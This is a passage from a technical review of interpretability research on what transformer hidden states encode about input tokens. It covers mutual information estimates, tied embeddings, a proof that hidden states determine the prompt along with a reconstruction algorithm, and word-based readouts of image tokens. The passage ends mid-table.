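$$I(T;H) = \sum_{t,h} p(t,h)\,\log_2 \frac{p(t,h)}{p(t)\,p(h)}$$

and it equals zero when the state says nothing about the token. The formula needs to know how often each state occurs with each token, but a vector of 512 real numbers almost never occurs twice. Voita and colleagues therefore grouped similar states together:

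1. They took the 1,000 most frequent words and word pieces and collected the hidden states at 5 million of their occurrences, at every layer of every model.
2. They sorted the states at each layer into 10,000 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that puts nearby vectors in the same group.
3. They replaced each state with the number of its cluster and computed the mutual information between cluster and token.

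With only two equally common tokens, "cat" and "sat", the mutual information between token and cluster is 1 bit if no cluster contains both, because the cluster number always identifies the token. It drops to 0.53 bits if every cluster is 90% one token and 10% the other, and to zero if every cluster is split evenly. For 1,000 equally common tokens, the maximum would be about 10 bits. Real tokens vary in frequency, so their maximum is lower.

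None of this involves the input embedding matrix. The estimate is closer to a probe than to EmbeddingLens, because it tests whether states of the same token lie near each other, regardless of where in the space they are.

### Three patterns

Information about the input token fell steadily from layer to layer in the next-word model, but much less in the translation encoder. This makes sense because the decoder needs the exact identity of each word to translate it, whereas a next-word model can drop details of a token that don't help predict what follows.

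The masked model lost information about the token at first, then recovered it in the top two layers. Voita and colleagues call these two phases context encoding and token reconstruction.

In that measurement, the masked model received ordinary text, where the token at each position is also the token the model should predict. A second measurement covered only positions where a random token had replaced the original. At those positions, information about the input token decreased from layer to layer, while information about the original token increased. The upper layers were therefore rebuilding the predicted token, which looks like recovery of the input only because the two tokens are normally the same.

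The same ambiguity affects BERT. If a late-layer hidden state at "cat" still identifies "cat", this may be partly because the model predicted the word from the rest of the sentence.

### How a position can regain lost information

A basic theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, seems to forbid this recovery. It holds that no amount of processing can add information about the original input. For all the states in a layer taken together, that is correct:

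$$I\big(T;\, H^{(\ell+1)}_{1},\dots,H^{(\ell+1)}_{n}\big) \;\le\; I\big(T;\, H^{(\ell)}_{1},\dots,H^{(\ell)}_{n}\big)$$

A single position can gain information about its input word from one layer to the next, even though the layer as a whole gains none, because attention lets it draw on other positions. The state at "cat" may lose information about the word while neighbouring states, which attended to it earlier, still contain a copy. Neighbours without a copy can also help, since few candidates fit a sentence that later mentions purring.

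The estimate can also rise without information from other positions. A state may encode the token in directions that hardly affect the distances between states, so the clusters mix different tokens. If a later layer amplifies the components along those directions, the clusters separate by token again. The clustering method can't distinguish this rise from one caused by information that arrived through attention.

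The partial return of token identity that Rizwan and colleagues found in Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 is probably of this second kind, because earlier positions in a left-to-right model never see the current token. This return also differs from the steady loss in the next-word model here. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the next-word model had only six layers and a trained map can use directions that clustering misses.

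### How far to trust the estimates

Voita and colleagues warn that mutual information is hard to estimate from a finite sample of high-dimensional vectors. Clustering the vectors makes their estimate too low because it discards every difference within a cluster. Chance makes it too high, because 1,000 tokens and 10,000 clusters can combine in 10 million ways, twice the number of token occurrences, so some accidental pairings will look informative. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel, so the shapes of the curves are more reliable than their heights.

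The estimate also covers only the 1,000 most common tokens in a vocabulary of about 32,000. In a separate measurement, common tokens changed more between layers than rare ones did in the next-word and translation models, so those models may lose less information about rare words than the curves suggest.

Here "loss" means that one can recover less by checking which states lie close together. As with token erasure, the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues is a reason not to read the word literally.

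To check the result without clusters, Voita and colleagues chose random words from the 5,000 most common. They mixed 1,000 states of each word with 9,000 states of words that had similar embeddings, such as "is", "are", "was" and "were". They then counted how many of a state's nearest neighbours came from the same word, where chance would give 10%. The curves closely resembled the earlier ones, which supports the clustering result, though both methods depend on distances between states.

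They also compared whole layers across models, using a form of canonical correlation analysis, which ignores linear changes of coordinates. Models trained on different tasks differed far more than models trained on the same task starting from different initial parameters, so the three patterns are unlikely to be accidents of individual training runs.

### Newer experiments on the objective

Diffusion language models, a newer kind of model, learn to fill in masked tokens and generate text by doing this over several rounds. In *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026) trained the 160-million-parameter Pythia architecture twice on 100 billion tokens of web text, once for next-token prediction and once for diffusion. They then made a similar comparison between the states of different layers, using cosine similarity.

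| Objective | Average similarity, first four layers | Average similarity, last four layers |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | 0.818 | 0.829 |
| Masked diffusion | 0.877 | 0.787 |

Each average covers 16 comparisons among four layers, which is only possible if each layer is also compared with itself. Those self-comparisons always score 1, so the real gaps between the two models are probably about a third larger. The diffusion model changed its states less in the early layers and more in the late ones. That fits the masked model of 2019, which rebuilt its tokens in layers near the top, but similarity between layers can't show which information changed.

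A model's final training task does not by itself determine how similar its layers are. In *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026) examined Dream-7B, a diffusion model that started from the trained weights of Qwen2.5, a next-token model. The similarity between Dream-7B's neighbouring layers closely followed that of Qwen2.5. LLaDA, which was trained by diffusion from the start, instead had a long run of nearly identical early layers. Some of LLaDA's similarity between layers is due to one dominant coordinate. When Conzelmann and colleagues left out its largest coordinate, the layers became less alike but remained more alike than those of Llama-3.1-8B.

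Mutual information can also change during training. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) estimated it at successive released checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B. They compared the direction of each state with random reference directions, which takes much less computation than clustering. Early in training, the states gained information about the next token. Over most of the remaining training, they slowly lost information about the input token while keeping what they had about the next one. The 1-billion-parameter version did not settle into this pattern and held proportionally more token information.

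Across 47 open models, those with less information about the input token tended to score better on benchmarks (a modest correlation of −0.38). This supports the idea that next-token training favours dropping details of the input, though a correlation can't show that dropping them helps. The estimates are averages over all layers, so they don't show where in the network the loss happens. Conklin and colleagues note that such estimates depend on the text sample and usually understate the true entropy. They also cite earlier disputes over whether such compression is general, or necessary for a network to work well on new data.

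### What a shared matrix learns

EmbeddingLens requires an embedding table, unlike clusters and random directions. In a tied model, the same table is used to embed input tokens and to compute output logits, and training doesn't optimize it equally for both uses.

*Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* already contained the main argument in 2016. Write $s_k$ for the shared row of token $k$. For a single prediction with input token $i$, the gradient of the loss is

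$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_k} = (p_k - y_k)\,h \;+\; \begin{cases} \partial \mathcal{L}/\partial e_i & \text{if } k = i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $h$ is the final hidden state, $p_k$ the predicted probability of token $k$ and $y_k$ its target, 1 or 0. The first term comes from the output role and adjusts every row in the vocabulary. The second comes from the input role and reaches only the row of the token that the model has just read. In a transformer it reaches the rows of all tokens in the passage, which is still a small part of the vocabulary.

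The paper confirmed the prediction in recurrent networks by comparing which pairs of words were close together in each table. The tied table's correlation with a separate output table was 0.65 in a small network and 0.77 in a large one. Its correlation with a separate input table was 0.31 in the small network and 0.45 in the large one.

Lopardo and colleagues asked whether the same holds for transformers. They mainly compared OLMo-1B, which is tied, with OLMo-1B-0724, an untied model with the same core architecture. Separately trained models have unrelated coordinate systems, so they first fitted a map from one embedding table to the other and then averaged the cosine similarity over all tokens. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, while an unrestricted linear map can also stretch the space.

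| Tables compared | No map | Rotation | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untied output and tied | 0.014 | 0.669 | 0.719 |
| Untied input and tied | 0.001 | 0.420 | 0.525 |
| Untied input and untied output | 0.012 | 0.440 | 0.574 |

A fitted map produces some agreement even between random tables. With about 50,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions, a linear map fitted and scored on the same tokens would reach a cosine of about $\sqrt{2{,}048/50{,}000} \approx 0.20$. A similar estimate for the best rotation gives 0.17. The tied table is closer to the output table than to the input table, but its score of 0.525 with the input table is also well above chance.

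A second test needs no map. For each token, the researchers compared its ten nearest neighbours in one table with its ten nearest in the other:

| Tied and untied model | Neighbours shared with output table | Neighbours shared with input table |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B and OLMo-1B-0724 | 73% | 50% |
| Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B | 71% | 37% |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B and Pythia-2.8B | 41% | 37% |

The last pair offers little support. Pythia's own input and output tables share 61% of their neighbours, more than either shares with GPT-Neo's table, so other differences between the two models matter at least as much as tying.

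None of these pairs differs only in tying. The OLMo models were trained on different versions of their dataset, and Qwen3-8B is twice the size of its partner. Each model also comes from a single training run. Still, the difference has the same direction in all three families and in the older recurrent networks, and the gradient formula gives a reason to expect it.

### Output gradients early in training

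An untied model has separate input and output embedding tables, so their changes during training can be measured separately. After 20,000 training steps, the output vectors of OLMo-1B-0724 had moved much further from their starting values than the input vectors had. Their average cosine with those values was 0.56, compared with 0.87 for the input vectors.

Lopardo and colleagues then trained a tied OLMo-1B from scratch and recorded the gradients from each role. In the first 1,000 steps, the output role supplied about 70% of the total gradient norm. To test whether this imbalance shapes the matrix, they trained another copy with the input gradients multiplied by five and stopped both runs after 10,000 steps:

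| Tied model | Cosine with untied input table | Cosine with untied output table |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 0.216 | 0.384 |
| Input gradients × 5 | 0.222 | 0.369 |

Both numbers moved in the expected direction, which is causal evidence that the gradients matter. But the shift is small for such a strong intervention. If the input role started with 30% of the gradient and the output role stayed the same, multiplying the input gradients by five would raise their share to about 68%, yet the matrix still looked much more like an output table. The size of the gradients therefore seems to explain only part of the bias. The number of rows each role reaches could explain another part. The optimizer may also have weakened the intervention, because Adam rescales its updates, so a gradient five times as large doesn't produce a step five times as long.

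The researchers also report that after 1,000 steps, even a tenfold increase raised the cosine with the input table only from 0.172 to 0.173. Random tables would give about 0.17 after a rotation, so there was probably nothing to measure yet. At 10,000 steps, the changed model was no better overall on a set of standard benchmarks, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text was slightly worse (36.64 instead of 35.71).

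### Possible costs for the early layers

If the shared rows mainly serve the output, the first layers may have to work with unsuitable inputs. Lopardo and colleagues looked for this effect with the tuned lens. At the input layer, the lens's prediction diverged from the model's final prediction by about 9.2 bits in the tied OLMo model and 7.0 bits in the untied one. The gap narrowed gradually over the following layers. They conclude that the first layers of a tied model contribute less effectively to the prediction, but acknowledge that later layers may make up for it.

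The gaps in the other two pairs are larger but less reliable. GPT-Neo started at about 17 bits and Qwen3-4B at about 25, compared with 7 and 12 for their untied partners. In the usual form of the tuned lens, which measures divergence from the final output, a lens that gave all 50,257 GPT-Neo tokens the same probability would score at most $\log_2 50{,}257 \approx 15.6$ bits. For Qwen3, with about 152,000 tokens, the limit is 17.2. A well-fitted lens should do better than a uniform one, so the corrections for these tied models had probably not finished training. The OLMo figures are below the limit, but slower fitting could also explain part of their gap.

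*Onóna* (Luo, Cai and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison because its tied and untied models used the same data and layers. The untied version's loss was higher by 0.009 nats at 142 million parameters and 0.003 at 330 million, despite its extra matrix. Two tied runs that differed only in their random seed were 0.008 apart, so these differences are close to noise. At this scale, tying doesn't seem to harm prediction. The experiment doesn't show what happens in larger models, nor does it cover the early layers.

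A tied model could avoid a penalty by rewriting the token immediately. *Copy Suppression* reports behavior that fits this explanation: GPT-2 Small does slightly better when the original embedding is deleted after the first MLP. The gain Lys and colleagues got from weakening the first layer's residual connection would also fit. Neither study repeated its test on an untied model, so the link to tying is still a guess. Deleting the embedding after the first MLP in both OLMo models would test it directly.

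### What resemblance means in tied and untied models

In a tied model, training shapes the input embeddings mostly for scoring next tokens. This doesn't affect the comparison before the first layer, because the hidden state starts as the input token's embedding. In later layers, resemblance to an embedding is ambiguous because the model uses the same vectors for prediction, so it could reflect either the input token or a predicted one.

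Suppose a model with tied embeddings has the row $(1, 0)$ for "Monday" and $(0.8, 0.6)$ for "Tuesday". The rows are similar because the words fit many of the same contexts, where the output table has to give them similar scores. In a list of weekdays, the state at "Monday" might retain nothing of "Monday" and point exactly towards "Tuesday". Its cosine with "Monday" would still be 0.8. A top-5 count would probably record the input token as still present, even though the match came entirely from the prediction. With separate tables, the input vector of "Monday" could be orthogonal to the output vector of "Tuesday". If the state again pointed exactly towards "Tuesday", its cosine with the input vector of "Monday" would then be zero.

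Unrelated tokens also tend to have more similar embeddings in tied tables. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, set a rough upper limit for the cosine between unrelated tokens at two standard deviations above the average cosine between tokens. This limit was 0.060 in the untied Qwen3-8B, 0.208 in the tied Qwen3-4B, and 0.351 in Gemma-2-2B, the tied model in which Lys and colleagues located the switch at layer 17. A cosine of 0.3 would therefore be unusually high in Qwen3-8B but not in Gemma-2-2B.

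Tying can't be the whole cause, as Guha notes. The value was only 0.090 in Gemma 2 27B, which has tied embeddings like the smaller Gemma models, but 0.230 in GPT-OSS-120B, which has untied embeddings.

Untied models allow a clearer distinction because each token has separate input and output vectors. In OLMo-1B-0724, the average cosine between a token's two vectors was 0.012. This comparison needs no map because both tables belong to the same model and connect to the same residual stream. Guha also found the two vectors largely orthogonal in several other untied models. If a state at "cat" is close to the input vector of "cat" and far from its output vector, the model has kept or rewritten the token in its input form. If the state is close only to the output vector, the model is probably predicting that "cat" comes next.

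This strengthens the result of Kaplan and colleagues, who found that Llama-2-7B forms a vector close to the input embedding of "cats" after reading "ca" and "ts". Llama 2 has separate input and output embedding matrices, and next-token training rewards alignment with output vectors, not input vectors. Predicting "cats" as the next token therefore can't easily explain the match, though it could in a model that uses one matrix for both.

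Of the three models that Lys and colleagues tested, only Mistral-7B-v0.3 has separate input and output embedding matrices. Gemma-2-2B is tied, and Shravan lists the Llama-3.2 family as tied too. Comparing Mistral's hidden states with both matrices would show how much of the input token's apparent survival is in the form of its input embedding.

The separation is less complete for trained probes. A linear map raises the average cosine between the input and output tables of OLMo-1B-0724 from 0.012 to 0.574. A probe that learns to return input embeddings could therefore learn part of this map and recover a token from a state that holds only the token's output vector.

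## Mathematical proof that hidden states determine the input

When a probe fails to recover a token, the hidden state may have lost it or may encode it in a form the probe can't read. In October 2025, Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the token is almost never strictly lost in decoder-only transformers, the left-to-right models behind most chatbots. Under their assumptions, different prompts lead to different hidden states, so an exact copy of the state determines the prompt. They also wrote an algorithm that reconstructs prompts from hidden states. Neither result requires a state to resemble its input embedding.

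### The theorem and its assumptions

A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Doubling a number is injective, but squaring is not, because 3 and −3 both give 9. Here the input is a prompt $s$, and the output $r(s;\theta)$ is the final hidden state at the prompt's last token in a model with parameters $\theta$. The theorem is that, almost surely,

$$s \neq s' \;\Longrightarrow\; r(s;\theta) \neq r(s';\theta)$$

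for all pairs of prompts at once. "Almost surely" means with probability one over the random choice of starting parameters. Exceptions exist, but a random draw has no chance of hitting them, just as a dart has no chance of landing exactly on a line without width.

The proof needs four assumptions:

- The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite, so there are finitely many prompts.
- The starting parameters come from a continuous distribution, such as a normal distribution.
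- Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps, on single examples or batches, with step sizes between 0 and 1.
- Every component is real-analytic, which means that a power series describes it exactly around each point.

The last assumption rules out ReLU, which has a kink at zero, but allows smooth activation functions such as GELU and SiLU. Nikolaou and colleagues checked 18 well-known models, including GPT-2, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and all of them use analytic activation functions.

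### Why coincidences are so rare

Take two different prompts and define the squared distance between their states:

$$D(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\rVert^2$$

The states coincide exactly where $D$ is zero. $D$ is analytic because it is built from analytic parts, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero.

A model with one parameter shows why analyticity matters. If the two states were $\theta^2$ and $2\theta$, they would coincide only at 0 and 2, and a random $\theta$ would equal neither. If they were $\max(0,\theta)$ and $\max(0,2\theta)$, they would coincide for every negative $\theta$. The kink at 0 lets the second pair agree on a whole range and then separate, which analytic functions can't do.

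It remains to show that $D$ isn't zero everywhere, and one choice of parameters that gives the two prompts different final states is enough. If the prompts end in different tokens, we can set all the layers' weights to zero. The layers then add nothing, so the final state is the input embedding, which can differ between the two tokens. If the prompts end in the same token but differ earlier, one attention head can copy information from the first difference to the last position. If the prompts have different lengths, their position vectors can differ.

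Each pair of prompts therefore rules out a zero-volume set of parameters. Since there are finitely many pairs, the union of these sets also has zero volume.

Training could undo this only by moving a set of starting parameters with nonzero volume into the collision set. A gradient descent step with step size $\eta$ replaces $\theta$ with $\theta - \eta\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)$. The step is locally invertible wherever the determinant of this map's derivative is nonzero, so it can't flatten a region with volume into a set with zero volume. The determinant is analytic, and Nikolaou and colleagues show that it is nonzero when all parameters are zero, so it can be zero only on a set with zero volume. The same argument applies to each step.

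*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the result to the states after each layer and to other smooth training methods, including an idealized version of Adam. It leaves out gradient clipping and low-precision updates, which are common in practice. The original proof treats the input and output matrices as separate parameters. Tying them doesn't affect the argument for random starting parameters, because the hidden states are computed before the output matrix $W_U$ is applied, but the part of the proof that covers training would need to be checked separately.

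The formal model adds position vectors to the token embeddings, but Llama and Gemma don't, which limits how far the result applies to them. When a prompt repeats one token in these models, attention averages identical vectors at every position, so the prompts "a" and "a a" have the same final state for every choice of parameters. A start-of-text token normally prevents this. The layer-by-layer version of the theorem allows for such cases, since the map at each layer is either injective for almost all parameters or not injective for any.

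### Reconstructing a prompt token by token

The reconstruction algorithm, SipIt, needs the model's weights and the hidden states at every position in one layer. It relies on the fact that the state at a position depends only on the token there and the tokens before it. If the earlier tokens are known, the current token is the only unknown.

Suppose the vocabulary is "a", "b" and "c", and the observed states at two positions are $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(-0.9, 0.3)$. The table gives invented embeddings and the states that the model computes for each candidate:

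| Candidate | Input embedding | State at position 1 | State at position 2, after "a" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.2, 0.9) |
| b | (0, 1) | (−0.8, 0.5) | (−0.9, 0.3) |
| c | (−1, 0) | (0.1, −0.9) | (0.5, −0.8) |

1. Run each candidate through the model as the first token. Only "a" gives $(0.6, 0.8)$, so the first token is "a".
2. Keep "a" and run "a a", "a b" and "a c" through the model. Only "a b" gives $(-0.9, 0.3)$ at the second position, so the second token is "b".
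3. With a longer prompt, keep "a b" and continue with the third position.

EmbeddingLens would get both tokens wrong. The first state has a cosine of 0.8 with the embedding of "b" and 0.6 with that of "a". The second has a cosine of 0.95 with "c" and 0.32 with "b". SipIt succeeds because it compares each observed state with states computed in the same context, so it doesn't matter how far the layers have moved the states from the embeddings.

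SipIt uses the embedding matrix to help decide which candidate tokens to try first. It adjusts a trial input vector by gradient descent to move the model's state towards the observed one, then tries the tokens whose rows of $W_E$ are closest to that vector. A poor ordering slows the search, but SipIt still accepts a token only if it reproduces the observed state.

For a prompt of $T$ tokens, the search tests at most $T \times |V|$ candidates, where $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. With 20 tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary, that is about a million candidates, compared with around $10^{94}$ possible prompts. This reduction depends on having the hidden state at every position. According to the theorem, the last state alone also determines the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for recovering the prompt from it to future work.

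### Collision tests and recovery results

To look for coincidences in trained models, Nikolaou and colleagues collected 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text, code and the Pile. They compared the last-token states of all 5 billion pairs and found no collisions at any layer they tested. Their threshold for a collision was a distance of $10^{-6}$. The smallest distances in three of the models were:

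| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |

The closest pairs they inspected in Llama and Mistral were pieces of Python code that differed only in line breaks at the end. In a harder test, they took the ten prompts with the closest states and added every vocabulary token, one at a time, to each. For Gemma-3-1B this gave about 343 billion pairs, and again they found no collisions. These tests cover a tiny share of all possible prompts, so they support the theorem but cannot prove it.

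SipIt recovered every token in the reconstruction tests, which ran on a single A100 graphics processor:

| Model | Prompts | Tokens per prompt | Weights | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 100 | 20 | not quantized | 28 s |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 50 | 10 | 4-bit | 112 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50 | 10 | 4-bit | 549 s |

Ten of the GPT-2 prompts were random token sequences, so SipIt doesn't depend on guessing plausible text. Trying candidates in random order also recovered everything, but took 3,890 seconds on average. With gradient guidance, the search in Mistral and Llama tested only about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token.

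In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) independently ran the released code on the last layer of GPT-2 Small. It recovered all 100 of their ten-token web prompts, taking 0.65 seconds per token.

### Rounding, noise and quantization

The theorem assumes real numbers with unlimited precision. With rounded numbers, exact injectivity can't hold for every possible prompt. A final state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries, so at 16 bits per entry it can take at most $2^{65{,}536}$ values. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so beyond a length of roughly 3,900 tokens there are more possible prompts than values, and some prompts must share a final state. Almost all of those prompts are meaningless strings, so this doesn't make collisions between ordinary texts likely. In tests with 16-bit numbers on Llama 3 and Qwen models, von Strauss found no identical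 states among prompts drawn from 100,000 film reviews and web texts.

The input can still be recovered when the observed states contain small errors. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest distance between the states of any two candidates at a position. Recovery is guaranteed if the error is smaller than $\Delta/2$, because the observed state is then closer to the right candidate than to any other. At position 2 in the example, the closest candidates are "a" and "b", at a distance of 1.25, so recovery is guaranteed for errors of up to about 0.62.

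Real margins can be much smaller. Llama's two closest first-layer states are 0.001 apart, so an error of just over 0.0005 could make their prompts impossible to distinguish. The distances between states grow with depth, but so do the states' lengths. When von Strauss divided the distances by the average length at each layer, the margins stayed roughly constant. Deeper layers are therefore more robust to noise of a fixed size, but not to noise that grows in proportion to the states.

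The effect of quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits, depends on what is quantized. Quantizing the weights creates a slightly different model, whose states for different inputs can still be far apart. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions with 8-bit or 4-bit weights. They also report that quantization more than doubled the smallest distances, but their figures for 4-bit weights show smaller increases in two of three models, from 1.136 to 1.748 in Mistral and from 1.274 to 2.281 in Llama. SipIt's success with 4-bit weights is weak evidence that it tolerates noise if the same quantized model produced both the observed and candidate states, because the correct candidate would then match exactly.

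Rounding the hidden states themselves is more damaging. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, von Strauss found no collisions after rounding states to 8 bits, but 1,713 colliding pairs at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. The method used one scale per layer, set by the largest entry in any state. If that entry is 50, a 4-bit step is about 6.7, and every entry smaller than about 3.3 becomes zero. When a few dimensions have very large entries, rounding can therefore erase the differences in all the others. A method with separate scales might cause fewer collisions.

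### Information in principle and readable information

The early claim that GPT-2 discards its input can therefore be roughly right about the direction of the hidden states but wrong about the information they contain. Token erasure in Llama makes the input tokens harder to recover with a linear probe, but the hidden states still determine them. The theorem doesn't cover the 93% linear recovery in BERT, because BERT isn't a left-to-right model.

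There is a similar consequence for mutual information. If the state $H_\ell$ after layer $\ell$ determines the token $T$, no uncertainty about the token remains, and

$$I(T;H_\ell) = H(T)$$

at every layer, where $H(T)$ is the entropy of the token, its uncertainty before anyone sees the state. In a model that satisfies the theorem, the exact value can't fall with depth, even if estimates based on clusters or random directions do.

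Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that missing information is not the reason when a probe fails. This is correct under their assumptions, but the theorem already holds for a model with random weights, before any training. Exact recovery of the input is therefore no evidence that the model has learned to preserve it, or that preserving it serves a purpose.

Even when a hidden state determines the input uniquely, that input can be hard to find. Słowikowski and Majewski also tested a search that adjusts a trial input vector without checking any tokens, then finds the nearest rows of $W_E$ and tests those. With 1,000 steps and up to 2,000 candidates per position, it recovered 66.9% of 450 ten-token prompts exactly. With 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates, a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, it recovered 97.5% of 200 prompts. Most failures involved common function words with many near neighbors in $W_E$.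 Wrong tokens were easy to detect because the recomputed state no longer matched the observed one.

Unlike these algorithms, a later layer can't run the model again for thousands of candidates, and it can only use differences that its weights can pick up. Suppose two tokens produce states that differ in only one entry, which is 0.500001 in one state and 0.500002 in the other. An exact comparison can tell the states apart, but in the 16-bit bfloat16 format both entries round to 0.5.

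Larger differences may also have little effect on the prediction. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) takes injectivity as given and asks how the recoverable information relates to the directions that the model uses. Its main tool is the Fisher information matrix

$$F_x = \mathbb{E}_{y}\!\left[\nabla_h \log p(y \mid h)\,\nabla_h \log p(y \mid h)^{\top}\right]$$

where $h$ is the hidden state for prompt $x$ and $y$ is a possible next token. For a direction $v$ of length 1, $v^\top F_x v$ measures how sensitive the next-token probabilities are to a small change along $v$. If the value is close to zero, a small difference in that direction can identify the input while barely affecting the prediction.

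Nikolaou and colleagues put 10,000 different Wikipedia passages before the words "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy", so that the models predicted "dog" every time. The final states still differed by at least 3.5 in Mistral and 6.2 in Llama-3.1-8B, even though an output-side readout of the top token would return "dog" for all of them.

The full list of next-token probabilities contains more information than the most likely token alone. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the proof from hidden states to next-token distributions under the same assumptions. In principle, the exact probabilities after "lazy" therefore also determine which Wikipedia passage came before.

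## Reading image tokens and other non-text inputs against word embeddings

When the input is text, researchers can check an input-side readout against the token that stood at each position. An image patch has no such token, so if EmbeddingLens returns "feathers" for a patch that shows a bird's wing, someone has to judge whether the word fits. Krojer et al. and Fan et al. both studied what image vectors contain before the language model's first layer. Both found content that corresponds to words, but they measured it differently and got very different figures.

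### From image patch to visual token

In a typical vision-language model, a vision encoder cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a vector. LLaVA-1.5, a much-studied open model, uses 576 patches. A projector, which can be as simple as one matrix, then converts these vectors to the width of the language model's embeddings. The results are the visual tokens $p_i$, which enter the first layer alongside the embeddings of the text:

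$$x = [\,p_1, \dots, p_{576},\; e_1, \dots, e_n\,]$$

Training adjusts the projector so that the model writes good captions or answers, and the loss is computed only on that text. The loss doesn't push any $p_i$ towards a particular row of $W_E$ or require the hidden state at an image position to predict the next token. The logit lens therefore has a weaker basis here than in text, where training gives every position a token to predict. Any real resemblance that EmbeddingLens shows between an input image token and a word must come from the encoder and projector.

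Earlier work suggested that visual tokens bear little resemblance to word embeddings. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) cited evidence that visual tokens have no meaning when decoded through the vocabulary, but their own test showed that the tokens carry information about objects. In LLaVA-1.5, they replaced the visual tokens at and next to an object's location with an average visual token. This changed about 33 of the 576 tokens, and the model stopped mentioning the object in 72% of the descriptions that had included it.

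The information was therefore at the object's own location before the first layer, but the test couldn't show whether it resembled any word.

### Soft prompts and speech

Researchers had already compared soft prompts with $W_E$. A soft prompt is a short series of vectors trained to make a frozen language model perform a task. Like visual tokens, these vectors don't have to match any word. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021) reports that the five nearest vocabulary embeddings of a trained prompt vector form tight groups of related words, while those of random vectors don't. Prompts for a set of yes-or-no questions often had neighbours such as "science" and "technology", and about a fifth of the questions concerned nature or science. When a vector was initialized as the embedding of a class label, the label often remained among its neighbours, so some of the resemblance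 may come from the initialization.

*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) tested whether such neighbours do the same job as the trained vectors. It trained soft prompts to adapt a vision-language model to new object classes, then replaced each trained vector with its nearest text token or image patch. Most of the improvement remained. When the query left out the class name, the vectors' nearest image patches showed the object, but when the name was present, the vectors didn't match the object and seemed to work as general instructions.

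*Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate* (Ògúnrèmí, Manning and colleagues, 2025) looked up the tokens nearest to the speech vectors that enter the language model in three systems. In models with the Whisper speech encoder, these tokens reflected the meaning of the speech in English, even for some languages absent from instruction tuning. In Phi-4-Multimodal, they were English words that sounded like the speech. The researchers suspect the difference depends on whether the encoder also learned to translate.

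A readout from speech can at least be checked against the word that was spoken. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026) scored three readouts this way and found that the spoken words were easiest to recover in the intermediate layers, even though the models had not been trained to transcribe speech.

### How LatentLens works

LatentLens, the method that Krojer and colleagues propose, replaces the rows of $W_E$ with hidden states of words in real sentences. It works as follows:

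1. Run a large collection of captions through the language model. The main version uses 2.99 million short descriptions from Visual Genome, a collection of annotated photographs.
2. Store the hidden states of the words at eight layers, with up to 20 examples per vocabulary token and layer.
3. Rank the stored states by cosine similarity to the visual token, as EmbeddingLens does with the rows of $W_E$, and return the best words with the captions they came from.

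The search covers all eight layers at once, so a visual token at the input can match a text state from layer 16. For a patch of a clock tower, one result was the word "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks".

An invented two-dimensional example shows how the choice of reference can change the answer. Suppose the input embeddings are $(1, 0)$ for "clocks" and $(0, 1)$ for "of", and the visual token is $(0.3, 0.9)$. Its cosine is 0.32 with "clocks" and 0.95 with "of", so EmbeddingLens returns "of". If the state of "clocks" in the caption is $(0.4, 0.9)$ at a middle layer, the visual token's cosine with that state is 0.995, so LatentLens returns "clocks".

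The model processes text from left to right, so each stored state reflects only the words before it. Krojer and colleagues examined 50 cases where the best match fitted the image, and judged that those words improved the description in 64% of them and were misleading in 8%.

### Fifteen models and an automatic judge

To control how the models learned to use images, Krojer and colleagues paired each of three language models (OLMo-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B) with each of three vision encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2). For each of the nine pairs, they trained a three-layer projector using detailed captions and froze all other weights, so the language models kept the embeddings and layers they had learned from text. The researchers also tested six existing vision-language models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

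GPT-5 judged 100 patches from different images for each model and layer. For each patch, it received the five best words from each readout and the image with a red box around the patch and its eight neighbours. It counted the patch as interpretable if at least one word named something in the box, described a related idea or named something elsewhere in the image.

The researchers labelled 1,020 cases themselves to check the judge. GPT-5 agreed with them in 84.4% of cases, giving a Cohen's kappa of 0.68. Kappa adjusts the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

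$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

These figures imply a chance agreement of about 51%. By the usual standards, 0.68 is substantial agreement, although the human labels came from the researchers developing the method.

Across all 15 models and the layers they tested, the average share of interpretable visual tokens was 32% with EmbeddingLens, 24% with the logit lens and 68% with LatentLens. The averages hide large differences between language models:

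| Models | EmbeddingLens | LatentLens |
|---|---|---|
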